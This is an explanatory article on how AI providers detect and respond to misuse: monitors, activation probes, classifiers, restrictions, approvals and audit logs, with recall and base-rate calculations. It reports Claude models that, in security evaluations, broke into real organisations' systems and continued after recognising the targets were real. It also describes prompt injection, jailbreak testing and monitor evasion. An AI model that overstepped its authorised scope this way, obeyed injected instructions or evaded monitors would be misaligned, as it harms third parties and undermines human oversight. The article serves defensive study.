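# Graduated responses to suspected misuse of language models: monitoring, sanctions, human approval and audit logs

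## What is a graduated response to misuse, and who carries it out?

A graduated response to misuse is a set of interventions, ordered by severity, that a company running a language model chooses from based on how strong the evidence is and how bad the harm would be. Misuse means using a model for a purpose that the company's rules forbid because it harms other people, such as fraud or breaking into computers. Responses range from declining to answer one question to closing the account and possibly telling the police. The practice consists of four controls. Monitors are automated systems that scan a model's inputs, outputs and actions and flag suspicious use. Restrictions change what a suspect account can do. Approval steps prevent an agent (a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or making payments) from taking a high-impact action until someone approves it. Audit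 logs keep a record that people can later use to work out what happened.

The provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many people instead use a product that another business, the deployer, has built on the provider's model, and they are the deployer's end users. "Operator" here means either company, where the difference does not matter. Other sources use different terms or definitions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operators" for deployers only, while OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls them "developers". *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines a firm that sells an AI system under its own name as a provider, even if the model inside came from someone else.

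### An invented case

Suppose a small firm sells a coding assistant built on a provider's model, and a man opens an account. In the first week he asks how websites store passwords and what a firewall does, as students often do. A monitor might label the conversation as being about security and would let it pass. There is nothing to restrict and no action to approve. The log is the only useful control at this stage, because without it nobody could tell in the third week that his questions had been getting narrower.

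In the second week he asks which versions of a common office remote-access program have known flaws, and how an outsider could tell which version a server is running. Both a system administrator and an attacker would need to know this, so a monitor that reads only the latest message has little evidence of his intent. One that also reads the first week's messages can detect where his requests are heading, but that evidence is far too weak to justify a ban. A proportionate step is to move the refusal boundary, the line between requests the model answers and requests it declines, so that the man still gets advice on patching but no working attack code. OpenAI does roughly this with a model it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company applies a stricter boundary to accounts it judges riskier, and it may prompt their holders to apply for trusted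 access, a programme that gives verified users abilities the general public does not get. The log should record the restriction and the reason for it in case he appeals.

In the third week he gives the agent the address of a server, says it belongs to his employer, and tells the agent to log in through the flaw and copy the customer database. Wrongly trusting him could now let him steal someone else's data. A second confirmation, meaning a separate approval after the original instruction and before the high-impact action, would make the agent wait before logging in. A thief would approve his own request, so the confirmation is useful only if it comes from another person or from software that compares the server with a list of systems the deployer knows this customer may test. A monitor reading the agent's commands could also halt the run, and the provider could suspend the account while a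 staff member investigates. If the agent had already got in, staff could use the log to find out which records it copied and whom to notify. The log would also help to clear the man if he turned out to be a tester with a signed contract.

### What each party can see and stop

The provider normally sees all its deployers' prompts and outputs, and it can also read the model's internal activity. It can refuse a request, cut off an answer halfway or suspend an account. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs, so it can check them as they pass but has much less to look back at. The provider also lacks context. It does not know who owns the server. It may not even know that the man exists, because his requests arrive under the coding firm's account.

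The remedy for that last problem is the safety identifier, a code that the deployer attaches to each request so that the provider can tell end users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to make the code by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it so that OpenAI does not learn the name. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when suspicious activity passes a threshold and the deployer has supplied identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the one user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the entire organisation, which in the invented case would cut off every customer of the coding firm because of one man.

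Unlike the provider, the deployer knows who pays, what the contract covers, and which tools the agent can reach and with whose passwords. OpenAI leaves the control of those tools to the deployer. It advises deployers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed action against an approved scope, deny what falls outside it, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for a human decision, and keep audit logs. If the review system is down, the agent should stop. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the deployer also has to keep a blocked user from opening a new account, because blocking an identifier achieves little if the user can get another one. Deployers may still miss misuse. Anthropic notes that they often do not follow conversations in real time, although by accepting its usage policies they take on responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms.

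End users see the agent's messages and results, and they can stop it or approve its next step. This oversight is a useful check on the agent, but it doesn't prevent misuse by the users themselves. The agent can decline an instruction or pause to ask, but whether it does depends on its training, so the other controls operate outside it.

### Malicious users, hijacked agents and agents that overstep

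If a monitor flags an agent for logging in to a stranger's server, the login could have at least three different explanations. The right response under one can be useless or unjust under another.

The user may be malicious. Then the provider should restrict or remove the user, and asking him to confirm the action is pointless.

Someone may instead have hijacked an honest person's account or agent. The familiar way is to use a stolen password, which OpenAI lists as a risk even among users it has verified. A newer way is prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, traces the problem to developers who put their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt and rely on the model to keep them apart. In his example, a job candidate with no access to a recruiter's CV-scoring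 system hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may obey.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely, because a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Providers have made these attacks harder. Gray Swan, a security company, tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can plant text on many web pages gets far more than 15 attempts, so the risk is still real. Operators should stop the agent, cut its permissions and tell the account holder, rather than ban him, since a ban would punish the victim. In this case he is also a good person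 to ask for confirmation, because he never wanted the action.

In the third story, nobody is malicious, but the agent has gone beyond its instructions. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour in its own coding traffic to overeagerness and a loose reading of what the user had permitted. The consequences can still be serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 security test runs, in six of which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Staff had told the models to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network and had said that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet reachable. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company and reached a database with several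 hundred rows of live data. The model eventually wrote in its reasoning in all four runs that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

These tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring used in Anthropic's released products, which the company believes would have blocked the attacks, so they are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen to customers. They do show that harm can occur without a bad actor, and that a provider may learn of it only from its logs, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. There was no one to ban, so the fixes were better isolation, closer monitoring and clearer instructions about what was in scope.

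OpenAI now builds separate safeguards for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in the coding product Codex, the company may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. This review makes sense only when the suspect is the agent rather than the user. But the first sign, such as a login to a stranger's server, can be identical in either case, so an investigator has to find out whether the user gave the instruction, the agent read it in a document, or the agent acted without one.

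### Why one yes-or-no filter is not enough

One problem with a single filter that blocks harmful requests and passes the rest is that many requests are dual-use, meaning the same answer serves both protection and attack. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, gives the example of a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, asking about an existing piece of malware. The model typically cannot verify who is asking. A filter that judges only the request has no basis for treating verified defenders differently, yet identity can greatly change how much a model helps. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the task was to build a demonstration that a software flaw is exploitable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings for verified defenders.

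Intent also tends to show only over time. In OpenAI's evaluations of conversations about violence and self-harm, typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also expects that a user may build a computer attack from permissible steps spread across sessions, accounts and products. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one way to detect such patterns, which is to summarise individual interactions and then examine the summaries together. This can expose an automated propaganda campaign whose separate posts look innocent.

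Mistakes also do harm, and three terms help describe them. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor or reviewer catches; the rest are misses. A false positive is a harmless case that a monitor flags or an operator blocks or punishes. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. When the base rate is low, even a good monitor can produce many more false positives than correct flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a monitor has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 90 harmful conversations and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

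Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows the flag. A second, slower check leaves hardly anyone worse off, but closing the account does serious harm. The harm from missing real misuse varies just as much. Askell and Carlsmith say the model should weigh how probable, severe, reversible and widespread that harm is, and add that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe choice. A single filter applies one threshold to all these cases, whereas a graduated response can take easily reversed measures early and wait for better evidence before taking others.

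### Where the approach came from

Most of these practices predate language models. Email services, forums and social networks have long warned, limited and suspended abusive accounts, and OpenAI polices much of ChatGPT the same way. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check prompts, answers and uploads, and the typical outcome is a warning or a blocked reply. The idea of layered defence comes from computer security, where engineers build several barriers on the assumption that each will sometimes fail.

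In 2024 Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, combined these measures for the worst cases in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. It proposes catching users who misuse models, because developers had failed to make models refuse reliably and might go on failing. For biology, the provider would keep dangerous knowledge out of its main model and offer a separate model with that knowledge only to customers who had shown a passport or similar proof of identity. Several different monitors would read the traffic, and experts would audit the most suspicious queries. The provider would permanently ban anyone the auditors found seeking a biological weapon and refer them to the FBI.

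Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers, and monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each harmful query. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. Weak monitors are enough because the attacker has to get past them repeatedly. If the monitors also send 0.1% of harmless queries to audit, an honest biologist who sends 100 queries has nearly a 10% chance that an auditor reads at least one. This is tolerable only because a flag leads to an audit rather than a ban.

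The multiplication assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. An attacker who finds one trick that evades all the monitors would escape every time, and Redwood Research names this as the way its scheme would fail. Redwood hopes that varied monitors make such a trick hard to find and that bans leave attackers little chance to practise. The risk also grows with the number of attackers. Among 200, one would probably get through, so the proposal has the provider shut down the service or sharply restrict it once more than three FBI investigations are open.

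In its 2024 proposal, Redwood Research thought looser control would be enough for computer crime. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model would do damage mainly by making their labour cheaper, and a provider might keep losses under $100 million by holding harmful queries below 100,000. This reasoning applied only if models were not vastly better than people, a condition that looks less secure now. OpenAI's assessment is that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For biology, OpenAI still reasons much as the 2024 proposal did. It worries less about one answer slipping past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. In computer security, an attacker may need only a single long agent session, which would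 give the provider only one chance to notice the misuse.

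## How do monitors find misuse in millions of conversations?

A provider that may get only one chance to notice an attack has to check every conversation, and a large provider handles millions a day, too many for staff to read. Using a second language model to read them all might double the cost of the service if that model were about as capable as the first, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Providers therefore run a cheap check on every conversation and an expensive check only on those the cheap one flags.

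### A cheap check, then an expensive one

OpenAI uses this design in GPT-6 Astra for two subjects, computer attacks and biological or chemical weapons. The first stage is a topic classifier, a small, fast model that separates text about these subjects from everything else. It checks only the subject, so it may flag a harmless question about how vaccines work. OpenAI runs more than one of these classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the text to the second stage.

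The second stage is a language model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety. It compares the answer with a threat taxonomy, a list of kinds of harmful help, and blocks the answer if it falls into a high-risk category. Some of these categories include legitimate work, such as fixing a failed experiment on a respiratory virus or running a large automated search for software flaws. OpenAI can allow some of this work for verified members of its trusted access programmes, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous help.

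In the invented case of the man with the coding assistant, the topic classifier would probably flag his early question about firewalls, and the second stage would let the answer through. An answer that helped him break into the server should fall into a blocked category.

The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so it makes sense to set the first stage to flag too much. Wrongly flagging a conversation there uses little more than some extra computing, and the user loses an answer only if the second stage makes the same mistake.

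OpenAI published recall figures for this design with GPT-5.6, the model family before Astra. The whole system caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases in a test set and 80.6% of the harmful cybersecurity cases. OpenAI made the test deliberately hard, using borderline conversations from real traffic, cases its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in real use. The figures therefore don't measure the share of everyday misuse the system catches. OpenAI also gave no false-positive rate with these figures, which matters because any monitor can reach high recall by flagging enough harmless people.

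In cybersecurity, OpenAI's checks on prompts and on answers seem to miss mostly the same cases. The prompt check caught 74.9%, the answer check 79.8%, and the two together 80.6%. If their misses were unrelated, and a case counted as caught when either check flagged it, the combined figure would have been about 95%. This is a problem for any scheme that, like Redwood Research's, multiplies many small chances of detection as though they were independent.

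### Reading the model's internal activity

Some monitors use the model's internal calculations instead of its text. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Engineers run conversations labelled harmful or harmless through the model and adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups.

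Probes take little extra compute because the model already computes the activations to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. A linear probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion parameters, used as a separate monitor, needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

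OpenAI calls its probes activation classifiers and introduced them with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, if the activations suggest that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the harm, the system blocks the rest of the answer; otherwise the text resumes. An honest user therefore sees only a pause when the probe raises a false alarm. OpenAI uses this system only for higher-risk uses, and it has to train new classifiers for every model because activation patterns differ.

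An operator that runs an open model on its own servers has no provider monitoring its use, but it can install probes itself. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) comes with trained probes for 29 open models. Another toolkit, *Undercurrent* (2026), has no trained probes but lets operators connect their own to a live model. Operators can run a probe inline, where it can stop the answer, or alongside the model, where it can only observe. If they run it inline, they must also decide whether the system sends answers unchecked or withholds them when the probe breaks down.

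### How Anthropic made checking cheaper

The cost of Anthropic's classifiers has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, in which one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what the model may and may not help with. In a test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, a news summary. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

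Each classifier in that design checked only half of the exchange, so attackers learned to arrange conversations in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues partly fixed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. This increased the compute needed for monitoring by half, so they put a classifier that used less compute in front of it, and later replaced that first classifier with a linear probe.

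In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier make less similar mistakes than two text classifiers do, so the pair catches more than either alone. The final system needs 3.5% of the computing the first-generation design needed in the same comparison. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran it as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

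The new design doesn't account for most of the drop from the earlier 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic. The exchange classifier alone refused 0.038%, slightly better than the final system.

Anthropic tested the systems by paying people to try to make them answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. Testers found 13 such attacks on the first-generation system in 695,000 attempts, and one on the final system in about 198,000. The first-generation rate would have produced about four on the final system, so the single success is encouraging but could partly be luck. The three newer designs together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, compared with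 about 19 at the first-generation rate. This is stronger evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps, although Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

These rates don't measure recall, because most of the 198,000 attempts were steps in a search for a working attack, and a person who finds one can reuse it.

### Why cybersecurity is harder

Dual-use requests are especially common in cybersecurity, so it is difficult to catch attackers without also flagging defenders. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes for Gemini to recognise harmful prompts about cybersecurity, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job. They report errors separately for different kinds of traffic.

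| Kind of traffic | Probe that averages the whole prompt | Probe that scores short windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Very long harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
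| Attacks inside very long prompts, missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks disguised by another model, missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a short harmful request barely changes the average across hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens of computer code. The better probe averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so one harmful passage is enough to raise the score. But a long harmless prompt contains many windows, and any of them can cause a false alarm. A variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens instead of windows flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

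Google then combined the probe with Flash. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends the uncertain cases to Flash. Flash examined about 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

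The weighting reflects a choice about who should bear the mistakes. Kramár and colleagues counted a false positive on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false positive on a harmless security question. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and ordinary users should almost never be flagged. Security professionals will therefore trigger the monitor much more often than other people. Google now uses probes of this kind in its public Gemini products, though Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who keep adapting.

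In the most recent study, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect misuse in agent sessions with Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They divided the sessions into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on over a million labelled chunks. They set it to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Reflection AI had trained it for this task, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy.

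The text monitors did better than the probe on other tests. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions while the probe judged each token as it came. All three text monitors in the study were also better than the probe at separating harmful from harmless single requests when the false-positive rate had to stay low. This fits Anthropic's finding that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both.

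With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's four processors. Running the probe on its own processor reduced output by only 0.6%, but the operator has to pay for a fifth processor.

At the same setting, the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in Reflection AI's main test, about ten times the rate on ordinary coding work. A monitor's false-positive rate depends on whose sessions it checks, so a provider can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of customer will hold for another.

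### When misuse is rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. The first stage of its monitoring flags 95 of the harmful conversations (95% recall) and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100,000. Only about one in a thousand flagged conversations is harmful, so if the provider acted on these flags alone, it would almost always be wrong.

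If a second stage then catches 90% of the harmful cases that reach it and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 500 harmless cases remain flagged. About 15% of these flags are correct (86 / (86 + 500)). The two stages together miss 14 or 15 harmful conversations, about five at the first and nine or ten at the second.

To make half the flags correct at the same recall, the provider would have to cut the combined false-positive rate to about one in 117,000. A higher base rate would help just as much. If 1,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, the same two stages would produce about 855 correct flags and 500 wrong ones. This is one reason to treat a flag differently when the account has a suspicious history.

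The assumed 0.5% false-positive rate at the second stage may be too low, because the harmless conversations that reach it are the ones that look most like misuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests but 14.09% of harmless security questions. If the second stage had that higher error rate, it would flag about 14,000 harmless conversations a day, and about one flag in 165 would be correct.

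At the rates Anthropic measured, a system handling 10 million conversations a day would escalate 5.5% of them (550,000) for a second check and refuse 0.05% (5,000). The share of those refusals that are mistakes depends on how many conversations are harmful, which the refusal rate alone doesn't show. At least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes if only 100 conversations were harmful, but most could be correct if several thousand were.

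Blocking a single answer on this evidence may be reasonable, especially for biological weapons, where a miss could be catastrophic. Automatically suspending every flagged account is much harder to defend, since in the example it would suspend about 500 innocent users a day, or more than 180,000 a year if nobody was flagged twice. A second flag on the same account adds evidence, but less than it may appear, because a penetration tester who does the same legitimate work every day will trip the same monitor every day.

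### Where people come in

Before imposing a serious penalty, providers usually have a person review the case. Whether this is practical depends mostly on the second stage. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per case, 586 flags take about 98 hours, or a day's work for about a dozen people. Without the second stage, the provider would need about 2,000 people. Many more strangers would also read harmless private conversations, which intrudes on users' privacy even when every reviewer reaches the right decision.

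Reviewers who take cases as they arrive may spend the morning on spam while a possible weapons case waits, so it makes sense to rank cases by the severity of the potential harm as well as the strength of the evidence. Automating more of the investigation can also shorten the queue. OpenAI sends accounts that pass a risk threshold to deeper automated review first, and to manual review only in some cases. It automates more when monitoring its own internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. But each added layer can also discard a real case before a person sees it.

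Reviewers can tell the provider how many of its flags are wrong, but they can't easily tell how many cases it misses. In the example, 14 or 15 harmful conversations are among almost 10 million unflagged ones, so staff would have to read about 700,000 of those at random to expect to find one. Providers therefore measure recall on test sets of known or invented cases, as OpenAI does, but real misuse may not resemble those cases. An attack that no one has thought of won't be in the test set, and the monitor may well miss it.

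### Long conversations and separate conversations

So far the monitors have mostly checked one exchange or session at a time. Google's results suggest that misuse is harder to catch when it develops gradually. Its better probe missed 8.58% of short attacks but 26.25% of attacks that began innocently and became harmful over several turns.

Reflection AI's probe keeps a running state, a small set of numbers that it updates at every token, so that earlier messages affect the score of the current one. In one synthetic test, a user asked an agent to check some machines as part of closing down a billing system, then told it to overwrite the accounting data so that nobody could recover it. The probe flagged the second request and the agent's reasoning before the agent issued the command, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. Even so, Alfano and colleagues found that every monitor they tested did worse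 as more text came before the chunk it was judging. Only 29 of their sessions went beyond 128,000 tokens, so there is little evidence about very long sessions.

A monitor costs more to run when it reads more history, and a provider can spend the extra money where the risk is highest. OpenAI has expanded the context its monitors consider for accounts it judges to pose a higher cybersecurity risk.

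None of this helps if the user starts a new conversation. Suppose a man writes one evening that he wants to hurt his former partner, and the next day asks in a new chat how to find out where someone works. The second request looks ordinary on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations when they are relevant to a serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes to respond more carefully, for example by withholding a detail or trying to calm the person down. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them to personalise ordinary answers.

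OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, it improved by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If the 52% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe, or from 60% to 91%.

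The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention, because a mistaken note can carry over into a person's later conversations. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it is weak evidence about the rare person whose note is wrong. The notes cover only violence and self-harm for now, so they wouldn't yet help with the man and his server, though OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

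Monitors can fail to link even the steps of one task when requests come through an API, the interface that deployers' software uses. OpenAI has a separate monitor for agents that exceed their instructions, and some API requests reach it without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can still check each of these requests and alert the customer, but it can't combine them into a single history or pause the task automatically.

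### Going back over stored traffic

A monitor that must finish before the user sees the next sentence has little time. Analysis of stored conversations can run for hours, use a much larger model, and compare thousands of accounts. Anthropic, for example, summarises interactions and then examines the summaries together. A provider that learns of a new kind of attack can also search stored conversations for earlier uses of it, which a live monitor cannot do.

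To label training data for Reflection AI's fast probe, Alfano and colleagues have a language model answer a series of policy questions about each chunk of a session. When an answer is uncertain, the procedure either moves to a more specific question or follows both possible paths, and it labels the chunk only if every path leads to the same verdict. This takes far more computing than a single pass by a text monitor, but a provider could use something similar as a slower second check on suspicious conversations before passing them to staff.

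Slow analysis can catch an attacker who spreads his work over weeks. It is too late to stop an agent that copies a database in ten minutes, though it can still show what the agent took. If a customer has zero data retention, there may be no stored conversations to examine.

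## What can a provider do short of banning an account?

Because most flags are wrong, a provider needs responses that do little harm to innocent users. The mildest is a short delay while more checks run, which OpenAI describes as an initial, lower-consequence step. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

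### Changing or blocking one answer

A provider can also steer an answer without blocking it. When a classifier detects that someone may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, the text that Claude reads along with the user's messages. A shop owner whom the classifier mistakes for a spammer still gets an answer, though it may be more cautious than she wanted. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the answer entirely.

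A provider can pass a suspect request to a less capable model, as Anthropic often does with its powerful Claude Fable models. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when a user asks for something like attack code, Claude's apps run the request again on a less capable Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic deliberately makes these blocks broad and tells Fable users to expect many of them in security work. If a user tries to extract the model's reasoning, neither model answers.

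The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page the user has never seen can trigger a block. Such a block is poor evidence of the user's intentions, so a provider shouldn't count it towards a ban.

Users could not always tell when such a switch happened. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI researchers had complained about Fable 5's restrictions on building advanced language models, and that Anthropic had agreed to make the restrictions visible. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had sent suspicious traffic in Codex to a weaker model, GPT-5.2. When OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* was written, only a test version of one Codex program showed users a notice, and OpenAI promised to extend the notice within days.

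If a provider switches a user to weaker answers without telling him, an attacker has less to learn from. But an honest user may rely on those answers, and he can't contest a decision he doesn't know about. Since most of the people a monitor flags are honest, visible restrictions seem better in ordinary cases.

### Restricting the account

Providers usually start by warning the customer. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes emailing Gemini API customers to understand what they are doing and help them comply. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, emails customers once it has confirmed abuse and usually lets them explain or fix the problem. A warning lets an honest customer supply context that the provider lacks, such as a contract to test a server, but it also alerts a real attacker. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account,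 so a deployer may receive one because of a few end users.

The provider can also monitor the account more closely. A copy, posted on the text-comparison site Diffchecker, of Anthropic's user-safety page describes "enhanced safety filters", which make the detection models more sensitive. Anthropic may apply them temporarily to users who repeatedly break its rules. A more sensitive monitor produces more flags even if the user's behaviour hasn't changed, and reviewers who don't allow for that may take the extra flags as confirmation of the original suspicion.

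A stricter refusal boundary goes further, because it changes what the user can get. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with two refusal boundaries for cybersecurity. Under the stricter one, the model refuses most of the dual-use tasks it would typically help with under the standard policy. OpenAI trained a similar mode for biology, in which Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers. That score doesn't measure how much legitimate work the mode prevents. The user still loses only some of the model's help. The man in the invented case could keep using it to write and debug ordinary code, and OpenAI might invite him to apply for trusted access if his security work was genuine.

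Throttling, which Google lists as "temporary usage limits", restricts how much someone can use a model in a given period. It can stop a spammer who needs thousands of messages, but it does little against somebody who needs one good answer. Turning off a particular capability of the model may work better against that person. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests suggested that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Anthropic therefore built a way to switch the tool off for accounts that show signs of misuse. OpenAI can also withdraw a model's advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities from an account.

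Suspension temporarily removes all access. When OpenAI suspends API access over suspicious cybersecurity activity, the suspension lasts seven days, and a customer who thinks it is a mistake can ask for access back sooner. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may also block individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. Under another set of checks, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly crosses a high risk threshold first gets an error and a warning email. It loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

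A ban is the last step, and how much it harms the customer depends on what else they use the account for. Google may permanently close a customer's access to the Gemini API "and other Google services". If those include email or stored files, a customer banned by mistake loses far more than access to a language model.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Gemini API | Microsoft, Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
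| Act on one answer | Delay or block it | Steer it, block it or use a weaker model | Flag it for possible review | Flag it for possible review |
| Contact the user | Warning email | Warning | Email about the intended use | Email, usually with a chance to explain or fix the problem |
| Restrict part of the service | Closer monitoring, stricter boundary, loss of advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities | More sensitive filters, loss of the computer-use tool | Usage limits | Loss of some capabilities |
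| Stop access for a time | Suspension | Account or organisation on hold | Suspension | Suspension |
| End access | Ban | Termination | Closure, possibly including other Google services | Termination |
| Way to object | Contact support | Request a review | Appeal link | Reply to the notice |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe more ways to restrict part of their service than Google and Microsoft do. The difference could be in what the companies publish as much as in what they do. OpenAI also says that its thresholds vary between products and will change over time.

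### Weighing suspicion against the cost of a mistake

A provider can choose among these steps by comparing the harm each would prevent with the harm each would do to an innocent user. Let p be the probability that the user is misusing the model, H the harm he would do if nobody intervened, r the share of that harm that a step prevents, and c the cost of the step to an innocent user. Then

net benefit of a step = p × r × H − (1 − p) × c

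and the provider should choose the step with the largest net benefit, or do nothing if every step has a negative one.

In his second week, the man with the coding assistant asks how to tell which version of a program a server is running. Suppose he would do $20,000 of damage if he were an attacker. A stricter boundary would prevent 80% of that damage and would cost an innocent man $50 in lost time. A ban would prevent only 95%, because he might return under another name, and would cost an innocent man $5,000, because his work depends on the tool.

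| Probability that he is an attacker | Net benefit of stricter boundary | Net benefit of ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | -$34 | -$4,976 |
| 15% | $2,358 | -$1,400 |
| 30% | $4,765 | $2,200 |
| 70% | $11,185 | $11,800 |

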